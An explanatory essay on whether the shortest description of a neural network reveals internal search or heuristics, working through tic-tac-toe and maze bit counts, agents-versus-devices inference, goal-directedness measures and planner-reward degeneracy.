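# Does the shortest description of a neural network show whether it is searching or following heuristics?

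## What is in dispute when people ask whether a network is searching?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs score well on some measure. After that the weights stay fixed, and successive layers of multiplication and addition turn each input into an output. Engineers call one such run a forward pass and its intermediate numbers activations. In the notation of Aquila Consortium's *Why neural networks don’t work and how to use them*, a network NN(w, α) maps input data d to an estimate τ of some target, where w is the weights and α is the remaining choices, such as the architecture.

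That account mentions no goals or plans. Researchers who study networks that play chess or solve puzzles often want to add that a network looks ahead, compares its options and picks the one that best serves some goal. Other researchers describe the same network as a large collection of rules of thumb. Both descriptions may fit everything the network does. One proposal is to prefer the shorter description, and a related one is to prefer the description that divides the network into the cleanest parts. If such a rule works, whether the network is searching could be a fact about the network, but otherwise it may depend only on how someone chooses to describe it.

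### Players with the same moves

A policy is the function from what a system observes to what it does. For a tic-tac-toe player, it gives a move for every board. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) imagines two tic-tac-toe players with the same policy. The first runs minimax, an algorithm that works through the possible continuations of the game and assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply. The second uses a lookup table, which lists the policy's action for each observation.

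*Lecture 10* (Charikar and Sadigh, 2019) applies minimax to a small tree. The player has three moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The outcomes are worth −50 or 50 after the first move, 1 or 3 after the second, and −5 or 15 after the third. The worst cases are −50, 1 and −5, so minimax picks the second move. The table player does none of this arithmetic. Its table need not be very big, since nine squares with three possible states each give at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards, most of which never come up in play.

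A third player could follow heuristics. A heuristic is a simple local rule that gives a good action in some cases without comparing possible outcomes, such as "complete a line if you can" or "otherwise block the opponent's line". According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. So a list of heuristics, a table and a search can all play perfectly, and if they break ties in the same way, we can't tell them apart by watching ordinary games.

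Shah separates his two players by changing the game so that three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays optimally, while the table player loses to anyone half competent. This is a good example, but it tests both whether a player searches and whether it takes the rules of the game as an input. Shah's minimax player does both. A minimax program with the old winning condition fixed in its code would search just as much after the change, but for the wrong outcome. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls a search algorithm "retargetable" if it takes its goal as an input. As the fixed program shows, a system can search without being retargetable from outside.

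Not everyone agrees that the table player lacks a goal. *three levels of motivation* considers a tic-tac-toe player whose maker has hard-coded a response to every situation, and concludes that if the player performs well enough, "optimising for tic-tac-toe performance" is still the best description because it predicts well. A reader of Shah's post argued instead that some goal-directed process must have filled in the table. The reply granted that some goal determined the table's contents, but added that the goal need not be inside the player. That seems right to me, and it seems to apply to search as well, since the table can answer without searching even if whoever wrote it may have searched.

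[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That reply seems right: whoever wrote the table may have searched, and the table can still answer without searching."]

A system can also search without having what most people would call a goal. Shah's example is an agent that searches through its actions and selects one that begins with the letter "A". Humans, by contrast, often pursue goals even though their brains contain no explicit goal used to choose actions.

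### A network has no source code to read

Anyone unsure whether one of the tic-tac-toe players is searching can read its program, but a trained network has only weights and activations, with no comments to explain them. Even small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC discusses three of them in detail and claims to fully understand the smallest, but not the largest.

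Anyone interpreting a network's weights has to decide what counts as knowledge and what counts as reasoning. For example, there are two ways to interpret a network that names the object in a photograph. On one reading, the weights hold a rich model of which patterns of pixels go with which objects, and the inference is trivial because the answer follows directly from the input. On the other, the weights hold a simple model of how objects produce images, and the forward pass performs a complex inference from the image back to its most likely cause. Researchers who study human vision disagree about the brain in a similar way, and the second view of the brain goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz.

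Each reading is a decomposition of the network's computation into parts with stated roles. For systems that act, the usual decomposition has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action and so expresses a goal, and a planner, which turns that goal into a policy. These are parts of a description, and the network need not contain a separate component for each. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting an "optimization module" that is clearly separate from the rest of the network.

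Knowing how engineers trained a network also doesn't show whether it is searching. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct optimisation, which works out an answer afresh for each situation, from amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping from problems to solutions and then applies it. Amos (2025), in *On amortized optimization for RL, Bayesian optimization, and biology*, reports that the learned mapping is faster by a factor of 25,000 or more in one family of models. A network that maps boards to moves in one forward pass looks amortised from outside, but a direct optimiser could still arise inside it, because solving the problem directly may be the best way to produce good answers. A possible early example in the post is language models that learn to solve linear regression problems, possibly by an internal version of gradient descent, the step-by-step method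 engineers use to train networks.

### Narrow and broad search

People disagree partly about what "search" means. In the narrow sense, search is a procedure that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against a goal and selects among them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made this sense central to AI safety. It defines an "optimizer" as a system that looks through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system", and it coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a learned model is itself an optimizer. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues) uses nearly the same definition: an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by an evaluation criterion.

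The narrow sense leaves out many optimizers. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides optimizers into selection and control processes, and observes that the 2019 definition covers only selection. A selection process can produce candidates and get direct feedback on how good each one is. A guided missile is a control process because it steers towards a target but flies only one path.

People don't enumerate much either. *Searching for Search* gives the example of chess masters, who remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit and so have far fewer possibilities to consider, though this advantage vanishes on random boards. Someone planning a long journey starts from constraints that hold for almost any destination, such as the need to book a flight. A network that worked like this might never represent a complete candidate plan, so a researcher who looked only for such plans could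 miss the search.

In the broad sense, search is anything that takes in a problem and returns a solution. One objection is that this includes a lookup table. *Searching for Search* proposes that a process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates does N bits of optimisation. By that measure, a table that returns one move out of eight does three bits of optimisation, the same as minimax would, so the measure doesn't show how the move was found.

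Defenders of the broad sense answer that search must be general. It has to accept problems from a wide class, and a tic-tac-toe table handles only one. This requirement excludes that table but still includes methods that nobody would ordinarily call search. Gauss–Jordan elimination, for example, solves systems of linear equations in general, but it does so without trying any candidate solutions. The requirement also doesn't exclude every table, because any finite class of problems can be covered by a table with one block of entries per problem. The problem with that table is its enormous length, so a defender of the broad sense who wants to exclude it has already begun to appeal to the length of descriptions.

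From here on, "search" has the narrow sense, which at least makes a claim about what happens inside the network. Such a claim is hard to make precise, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) does this for the related idea of a world model. Its criteria require, roughly, that the network's computation pass through a representation of the process that generated the data. However, the paper leaves the effects of actions to future work, and a procedure that compares plans by their outcomes needs some account of those effects.

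### Counting the length of a description

Search might be the shorter description of a network because a search procedure can be shorter than a list of the choices it produces. Hubinger and colleagues describe an inner optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it implements, in a passage that *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* discusses. In an example from *Searching for Search*, a program much shorter than a book of chess openings could, in principle, find the same openings by looking through the consequences of moves. The original argument was about what training tends to produce, but the claim about length can be made separately, about how best to describe a network that already exists.

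Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a given coding language, which is a fixed scheme for writing descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a given language, that outputs it. Most objects have no short program. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so they can't all have shorter descriptions, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The shortest description of a table filled in at random will almost certainly be about as long as the table itself. A large policy that does have a short description therefore needs an explanation.

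Descriptions of real systems are rarely exact, and the minimum description length principle (MDL) allows for this with a two-part code. It says to prefer the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D given H) is the length of the data D stated with the hypothesis's help. The second part is, in effect, a list of corrections.

Suppose that someone wants to record on which of 364 days a shop opened. Recording each day separately takes 364 bits. The hypothesis "open except on Sundays" might take 40 bits to state, but the shop also closed on three weekday holidays, which the hypothesis gets wrong. It takes 9 bits to give the number of exceptions and 9 more to identify each one, so the total is 40 + 36 = 76 bits. A fuller hypothesis, "open except on Sundays and public holidays", might take 70 bits. It has no exceptions, but it still takes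 9 bits to say that the number is zero, so the total is 79 bits, 3 more than with the cruder hypothesis. Over ten such years, with thirty holidays and 12 bits for each number, the total is 412 bits with the cruder hypothesis and only 82 with the fuller one.

D might be a network's moves, and H might be "minimax with this goal". The corrections would list every move that minimax predicts incorrectly. A complete lookup table needs no corrections, but L(H) then makes up the whole description length.

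### Four tests

A shorter total is not yet a fact about what a network is doing. For that, a simplicity measure has to pass four tests.

1. The language test: the same description wins in every reasonable coding language.
2. The aspect test: the same description wins whichever aspect of the system it describes, whether behaviour, weights or internal steps.
3. The margin test: it wins by a clear margin.
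4. The prediction test: it predicts what the network will do on new inputs, or after someone intervenes on its internals.

The shop example shows why the language and margin tests should be used together. The 70-bit figure depends on the language having a short expression for "public holiday". Without one, the fuller hypothesis would have to list the dates, which would make its description longer. A small change of vocabulary can therefore erase a lead of 3 bits, but is less likely to erase a lead of 330.

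The aspect test is easy to overlook. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, cannot loop within a forward pass. *Searching for Search* points out that if an algorithm uses an evaluation routine several times, the network must therefore learn the routine separately in several places. A description of the network's moves can state the routine once, but a description of its weights has to account for every copy and any small differences training left between them. "It searches" could therefore be the shortest account of the behaviour but a poor account of the weights.

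On the prediction test, Shah distinguishes two things people might mean when they say that a goal predicts an agent's behaviour in new situations. They might mean that they know so little about the agent that the goal is their best available model, even if it is rather inaccurate. Or they might mean that the goal predicts the behaviour very accurately. Only the second is a claim about the agent. A short description of the agent's past moves is compatible with either. For example, "it plays to win" summarises every game the table player has played, but it fails to predict the player's moves in the first game under the reversed rule.

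## When is a search with a goal shorter than a list of heuristics?

A lookup table needs another entry for every new situation its player can meet, but a search procedure with a goal may need nothing extra. Michele Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) uses this difference to propose that if naming a goal gives a short description of what an agent does, however large its environment becomes, that is a sign the agent has the goal.

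The proposal treats a policy as a string with one action for each observation. Let |O| be the number of possible observations, and let D be data about the environment, such as the layout of a maze. K(π | D) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the policy π when the program gets D for free. For a typical lookup table, Campolo expects

K(π | D) ≈ |O|,

because most tables, like most strings, have no short description. With four possible actions the length is closer to 2|O| bits, since it takes two bits to pick one action out of four. Either way, the table grows in proportion to the environment.

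The contrast is with a policy from reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that use trial and error to find a policy that collects a lot of reward. Campolo writes such a policy as

π = RL(p(D)),

where p is a procedure that reads the data about the environment and returns a reward function. In a maze, p could assign a reward of 1 to the exit and the same small negative reward to every other square. All p has to do is recognise the exit, so it is short, and it works unchanged in a larger maze. RL here stands for an idealised procedure that always finds the best policy, so it doesn't get longer either. If p instead gave each square its own value with no pattern, p would be about as long as the table and the description would save nothing. The distinction has to rest on the length of p, because some reward function will produce any policy at all.

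A short description of this kind does not show how hard the agent pursues its goal. Campolo considers a quantilizer, which ranks its options as a maximiser would but then picks one at random from the top portion. Describing it takes almost exactly as many bits as describing the maximiser.

### A grid with one exit

Campolo gives no numbers, but the description lengths for the maze are easy to calculate. Take a square grid of n cells with four possible moves and one exit. Walls block some of the moves, but the layout is given, so it doesn't add to the length of the description. A table needs two bits for each cell except the exit, or 2(n − 1) bits in total. A search program tries out routes from the current cell, counts their steps and returns the first step of the shortest. Assume that its code takes 800 bits, including a fixed rule for choosing between equally short routes. The exit's position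 takes another log2 n bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick one cell out of n.

| Grid | Table (bits) | Search (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 798 | 809 |
| 21 × 21 | 880 | 809 |
| 100 × 100 | 19,998 | 813 |

The table is shorter on the 20 × 20 grid, and the search is shorter from 21 × 21 upwards. The figure of 800 bits for the planner is invented, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If the planner took 1,600 bits, the search would first be shorter on a 29 × 29 grid.

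Real search programs can be short. Óscar Toledo Gutiérrez's *Toledo Atomchess Game* presents a chess program that takes 326 bytes (2,608 bits) of machine code for ordinary PC processors. The 446-byte version, which he lists in full, looks three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one side. Its goal takes up very little of that code. Six bytes hold the values of the pieces, from 10 for a pawn to 90 for a queen, and a few instructions check whether a move captures the king. A fuller version with castling, en passant and promotion takes 779 bytes. So 100 bytes for a program that only has to find its way around a grid is not absurd. The length of an existing program is also only an upper limit on the shortest possible length. Toledo Gutiérrez's first version took 481 bytes, and he removed about a third of that over the next five years while the program went on doing much the same job.

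Whether the description has to include the maze's layout matters more than the exact length of the planner. The 21 × 21 grid has 840 pairs of neighbouring cells, and each pair may or may not have a wall between them, so an arbitrary layout takes 840 bits. A search needs the layout, and including it would bring the search's description to 1,649 bits. The table would still take 880 bits, because its entries already take account of the walls. If a network has learned to escape from one maze and never receives the layout as an input, "it searches" is a shorter description of its policy only if the layout's bits aren't counted.

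Trained networks also make mistakes, and a description has to record them. On the 21 × 21 grid, naming a cell takes about 8.8 bits and specifying which of the other three moves the network makes there takes 1.6, so each departure from the search's choice adds about 10.4 bits. Stating the number of departures adds another 8.8. Before counting mistakes, the search's description is 71 bits shorter than the table, so seven mistakes are enough to make it longer. On the 100 × 100 grid, the search's description would still be shorter with nearly 1,300 mistakes. Campolo suggests that engineers might deliberately build agents like this, with a compact goal plus some hand-written behaviour for unusual situations that the goal would handle badly.

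### The rival is a short rule

Rohin Shah, whose two tic-tac-toe players were Campolo's starting point, replied that low complexity is not enough for an agent to have a goal. A policy that always chooses action A has an extremely short description, but he would not call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, mainly because such an agent does nothing to ensure it can still perform A if something goes wrong, and suggested calling what it lacks "robustness". The discussion under *Goals and short descriptions* also raised a second possible missing property, locality. The agent's goal concerns only its own output, whereas people usually mean goals about the state of the world. The reply called locality a useful distinction but didn't accept that every goal must be about the world.

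Shah ran into the same difficulty earlier. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he wanted to count "human well-being" as a goal but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and admitted that he had no theoretical way to separate them. Robustness and locality may well help separate them, but neither concerns description length.

Description length does better if the question is only whether the agent searches. "Always do A" is shorter than "look through the actions and pick the one that best satisfies the goal of being A", because the second description has to include both A and a planner. So the shortest description of Shah's agent contains no search, which is correct. A description with search should be compared with the alternatives, since it could be short without being the shortest.

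The table in the grid example was a weak comparison for the search, because heuristics can be much shorter than a table. If the grid has no walls, the rule "close the horizontal gap to the exit, then the vertical gap" always produces a shortest route. It is a heuristic in the plain sense, since it never compares one route with another. Describing it might take 100 bits plus the exit's position, or about 109 bits on the 21 × 21 grid. That is 700 bits shorter than the search, and the gap to the table is larger still. The search should therefore be compared with the best compressed set of heuristics, since a comparison with a raw table shows very little.

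Walls bring the search back into contention, because the rule will sometimes send the agent into one. Each cell where the rule gives the wrong move costs the same 10.4 bits as before. With k exceptions on the 21 × 21 grid, the rule costs about

100 + 8.8 + 8.8 + 10.4k bits,

where the two middle terms give the exit and the number of exceptions. This stays below the search's 809 bits for up to 66 exceptions, or 15% of the cells.

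Even 66 is too low a limit, because naming the cells one at a time uses bits to record their order, which doesn't matter. A code that identifies the whole set at once could fit about 170 exceptions in the same number of bits. Regular walls shorten the list further. Suppose a straight vertical wall blocks 13 cells in one column, and the agent should go up at each of them. Listing those exceptions separately takes 135 bits, but a second rule, "in this column, between these two rows, go up", takes about 15. The search is shorter only if the right moves depend on the walls in ways that no small set of rules captures.

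Which description is shorter also depends on how many environments it has to cover. Suppose a network receives the layout as an input and can escape from many mazes, each of them 21 × 21 and each with 30 exceptions to the rule. Stating the rule takes 100 bits once, but every maze adds about 329 bits for its exit and its list of exceptions. Stating the search takes 800 bits once, and every maze adds only 8.8 for its exit. The rule with its exceptions is shorter for one maze, at 429 bits to 809, and for two, at 757 to 818. For three mazes it is longer, at 1,086 to 826, and the gap widens with each further maze. This is the best case for Campolo's proposal, which concerns an agent's behaviour across environments rather than its moves in any one of them. But someone who goes by the shortest description should say that the network follows a rule with exceptions when describing two mazes and that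 it searches when describing three, even though the network is the same.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) applies a similar count to games. It starts with a limited set of hand-derived tactical conditions, then counts the override-table entries still needed for optimal play in every position. This count is the "residual description length" of optimal play under those conditions. It is an upper bound, since better conditions might leave fewer entries. Optimal play is also an easier target than a particular trained network, because any optimal move is acceptable, whereas a description of the network has to reproduce its choice between equally good moves.

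A rival without a goal also appears in Adam Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021). Shimi treats a goal as a function that picks out, for each environment, the states to reach. He scores each candidate goal on four factors:

- complexity, which is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity on a rescaled range;
- generalisation, or how often the system reaches the goal across environments, with a correction for goals that random moves would reach anyway;
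- efficiency, or how quickly it gets there compared with the best policy for that goal;
- explainability, or how closely its actions match those that a policy trained on the goal would favour.

A candidate goal must also be simpler than the shortest program for the system itself. Otherwise the "goal" could be to reach whatever states the system ends up in, which would fit the system's behavior perfectly without explaining it. The same requirement rules out nearly every goal for Shah's agent, because hardly any goal is shorter than the program "always do A". Shimi then asks whether a simple model with no goal predicts the system better than the best goal does. In the open room, the horizontal-then-vertical rule would be that model.

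Shimi uses complexity only to choose between goals that score about equally on the other factors. One commenter objected that the formulas were arbitrary. For example, adding a constant to every value in a value function changes the explainability score but not the preferences the function expresses. The commenter concluded that the scores were proxies for the intuitive ideas and would break down as proxies do, and Shimi came to agree. This criticism applies most strongly to the explainability factor. But a definition that weighs complexity against three other scores also needs a way to set their relative weights, and the idea of a goal doesn't provide one.

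### Function, weights and a single run

All the totals so far are for descriptions of the policy, which is a function. We could also describe a trained network's weights, or the computation it performs on a single run. The shortest descriptions of these can be very different, as Steve Byrnes pointed out in an exchange with Campolo in the comments on *Goals and short descriptions*.

Byrnes distinguished agents that search from agents he called discriminative, which go directly from sensory inputs to an action. He expected search methods to be algorithmically simpler and to need less data, but to run more slowly. Campolo asked whether pulling a hand back from a fire by reflex would be discriminative, given that the brain doesn't process the signal. Byrnes agreed that it would be but rejected that reason, because an ordinary image classifier processes its input in many steps and is still discriminative.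 It never tries out different explanations of the image to see which fits best.

Byrnes's puzzle was about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The goal "win at chess" is simple to describe, and adding minimax search makes the description hardly any longer. But reinforcement learning with the same goal produces a network full of information about which arrangements of pieces are good. He asked in what sense that network is as simple as the goal.

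Campolo answered that minimax and an idealised RL procedure both stay the same length as the environment grows. Either could produce a winning policy for chess on a larger board, whereas a lookup table would need new entries. Byrnes then asked whether the complexity of a trained agent is the length of the code that checks for checkmate (say, 100 bytes), the code that trains the agent (say, 50,000 bytes) or the network at the agent's core (say, a billion bytes for a billion parameters).

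Byrnes guessed that Campolo would say 50,000, because a program could spend a year on self-play to work out the billion parameters and then run the resulting network, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the time this takes. By the same reasoning, someone with unlimited time and storage could turn any searching agent into an equivalent discriminative one by training a discriminative agent on a googol (10^100) of the searching agent's answers. Byrnes concluded that his original question was really about the complexity of the algorithms "actually in operation as the agent acts in the world".

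Each of the three figures is the length of something real. The 100 bytes describe the goal, which doesn't determine the network's moves, since many different networks could come out of training with that goal. The 50,000 bytes describe the function and the weights together, as long as they include any random choices made in training. The billion bytes describe the weights as the machine stores them. (AlphaZero also runs a tree search, written by its engineers, around its network. Nobody has to interpret weights to find that one, so the puzzle concerns the network alone.)

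Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same gap in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe, but the trained network stores megabytes of information. They argue that the rules and algorithm look equivalent to the trained network only to an observer with unlimited computing power. They also warn that the size of the raw weights can greatly overstate how much information the weights contain, so Byrnes's billion bytes should be treated as an upper bound.

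They instead encode the training process. One of their methods adds up, over all of training, how many more bits it takes to encode each new example with the half-trained network than with the finished one. Another encodes a run in which a student network learns from data that a teacher network generates. The first estimate is typically several times larger than the second. So even for the weights alone, the number of bits depends heavily on the counting method.

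A network that stores a table shows why it matters whether we are describing a network's function or how it computes that function. Suppose a network for a 100 × 100 maze has 9,999 hidden units, one for each cell except the exit. Each unit becomes active only when the input is its cell, and its outgoing connection selects a stored move, which is the same move a search program would output. If the maze's layout is given and doesn't count toward the description's length, the search program describes the network's function in about 813 bits, while the table takes almost 20,000. If the walls are so irregular that no short set of rules gives the same moves, the search program is the shortest description of the function. But the network itself doesn't search, because on every run one unit becomes active and one connection selects the move.

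Describing the weights would not correct the error, because the shortest description of these weights probably contains the search as well. A program can run the search from each cell in turn and write the answer into the matching connection, which adds only a short loop to the 813 bits. Byrnes's 50,000 bytes of training code are also a compact description of how the weights were produced, and the process that produces a table can include a lot of searching even if the table itself contains no search.

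Conversely, the shortest description can omit a search that the network performs. A network in the open room might generate several routes in its layers, count their steps and select the shortest, always preferring the horizontal move in a tie. The shortest description of its function would still be the 109-bit rule, which contains no search.

The last option is to describe the computation on a single run, which is what Byrnes had in mind. Counting bits alone doesn't show whether the network is searching here either, because a program could find the table network's move by searching and then print the activations the table network would have shown. To exclude that program, we have to require that the steps of the description correspond to the steps of the network, which is faithfulness in the stricter sense.

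Campolo also remarks that if a policy comes from a short goal, an error in the goal can spread through the whole policy. This suggests a way to check whether a network is searching. If it searches for a stored exit, changing the few numbers that represent the exit's position should redirect the agent towards the new exit in many cells at once. In the table network, changing a single connection can alter the move in at most one cell.

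## Can behaviour alone show that a system searches for a goal?

The maze example compared one search program with one set of rules. Judging an unfamiliar system is harder, because it might have any of many goals or follow many different rules. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares whole classes of description instead, using Bayes' rule. This rule calculates how probable a hypothesis is after an observation from how probable it was before and how well it predicted the observation.

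### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished the physical stance, which predicts a system using the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, which predicts it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

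Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into two classes. A device is a mapping from the history of inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. An agent is a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does, together with a procedure that chooses actions to score well. Let x be the inputs and y the outputs. If device d has prior weight w_d and gives the observed outputs the probability d(y | x), the class of devices as a whole gives them

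M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x).

The agents' total, M_g, has the same form, with a weight for each utility function. Each class starts with a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The Bayesian method is closely related to counting bits. In its most general version, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. The negative base-2 logarithm of this weight times the likelihood is then ℓ plus the number of bits needed to state the outputs with the device's help. This sum is the two-part total used in minimum description length. The Bayesian method mainly differs because it gives some weight to every good description, not only the shortest.

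The experiments use a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible moves give 24 situations. In each situation, the probability of a move is (times the move was made there so far + 1) / (visits to the situation so far + 4). An agent has one of the balloons as its goal, and each balloon has a weight of 1/4. The agent takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and another step otherwise, and the method averages over ε. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each class assigned to the moves, so lower is better.

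| Trajectory | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A lead of 6.85, as on the way to the magenta balloon, means odds of more than 900 to 1 that the system is an agent. The slow route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but the method still attributes it to an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach. For the random moves, the method gives devices a probability of 0.92, although neither class predicts the moves well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either class's score. The probabilities of the two classes must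 add up to 1, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other predicted the moves worse.

The result for the changing target depends on the assumption that agents can switch goals. Orseau and colleagues let the agent do so at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that assumption, the agents' figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and devices explain the behaviour much better.

The result also depends on which parts of each class's description are counted. In the maze example the planner added 800 bits, but here the planner and the map add none, and naming one of the four balloons adds only two. The agents' biggest lead in the table, 34.18, is about 49 bits. If planning took just 50 bits more to describe than the devices' prediction rule, devices would score better on every trajectory. Longer trajectories could make up for a fixed difference like this, but these are too short.

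Counting the planner towards the description length is hard in the most general version. If devices can be any computable programs, one of them is an interpreter that runs agents. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the interpreter, however long the trajectory is. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises computing time, which weakens this limit. But if agents' planning time still isn't penalised, the penalty on devices may become so large that everything looks like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each utility function twice, a practical adjustment that doesn't follow from the idea of agency.

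Calling a system an "agent" was not meant to imply that it searches. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network plays well even without the program's tree search, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than its list of weights. They consider it a strong case for the intentional stance, even though they describe it as entirely reactive.

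### Predicting better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which leaves out the comparison with devices and measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's actions.

A goal by itself doesn't predict much, because a system may pursue it well or badly. So for each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MEG takes the most random policy that reaches exactly that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, these policies form one family, π_β. At β = 0 the actions are random. As β grows the policy picks the best actions more reliably, and when β is negative it prefers the worst ones. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

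MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, a is the action it takes in situation s, and |A| is the number of actions available. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The best-fitting member of the family has β = ln 2 and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's move is −0.50. A coin toss would give −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

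The measure has some sensible properties. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and the score is zero if the system acts at random or if its actions can't affect the utility. However, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a policy a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

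If nobody knows the utility function, MEG takes the highest score over a class of candidate functions. For this, the experiments use a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

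In one experiment, raising the share of random actions in the policies from 10% to 50% lowered the score for the true reward from 2.4 to 0.20 and the best score over the class of candidates from 26.1 to 2.9. The scores should fall as actions become more random, but 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that acts optimally nine times in ten. This is probably because the family π_β assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas a random action is as likely to lead onto the cliff as to cause a harmless detour. If so, the score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as on how many it makes.

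The other experiment enlarged the goal to two, three and then four squares, using an optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues say the score generally fell because more policies do well at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence of having it. The best score among the candidate utility functions stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. With four goal squares, this narrower goal scores 35.4, nearly twice the score of the true reward.

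A high score also doesn't rule out heuristics, because MEG compares the goal only with chance. For example, the horizontal-then-vertical rule for the open room would get at least half the maximum score for a utility function that rewards reaching the exit quickly.

Both measures take only a system's behaviour as input, so they give the same result for the minimax tic-tac-toe player and the table player. Behaviour can be evidence about how well a goal predicts what a system does, but it can't show by itself that the system searches.

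### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Even a system's goal is uncertain from its behaviour unless we make assumptions about how it plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed this for a machine that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out both the person's reward function R and their planner p, the function that turns R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

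The machine in their argument already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer won't help it. Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.
- For every planner p that can produce π at all, some reward function R gives p(R) = π.

A planner that ignores its reward and always returns π proves the first part. The second part follows from what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. So even complete knowledge of behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Inferring the wrong one could also lead to a large loss. Whatever policy the machine adopts to help the person, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

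Theorems like this usually stop being a problem once we prefer simple hypotheses, so one might expect the true planner and reward to be the simplest pair. Lemma 6 gives three pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

1. (p_π, 0): an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere.
2. (p_g, R_π): a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
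3. (−p_g, −R_π): a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the previous reward.

For a person who buys an umbrella, these say that the person would have bought it whatever they wanted, that they wanted nothing except to perform that very action, or that they hated performing it and always do what they hate most. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. None of them is a sensible account of the person, but they are all very short, for the following reasons:

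1. Anyone who has a compatible pair (p, R) can get the policy by applying p to R. This takes one short instruction, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where K is Kolmogorov complexity and a is the length of the instruction.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it. For the indifferent planner the instruction is "ignore the reward and return π". So K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b, where b is also small.
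3. Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

The last line holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest. The indifferent planner with zero reward is therefore within a + b bits of the minimum, and a and b don't depend on how complicated the policy is. The same argument covers the other two degenerate pairs, since a short loop can find the action with the highest or lowest reward.

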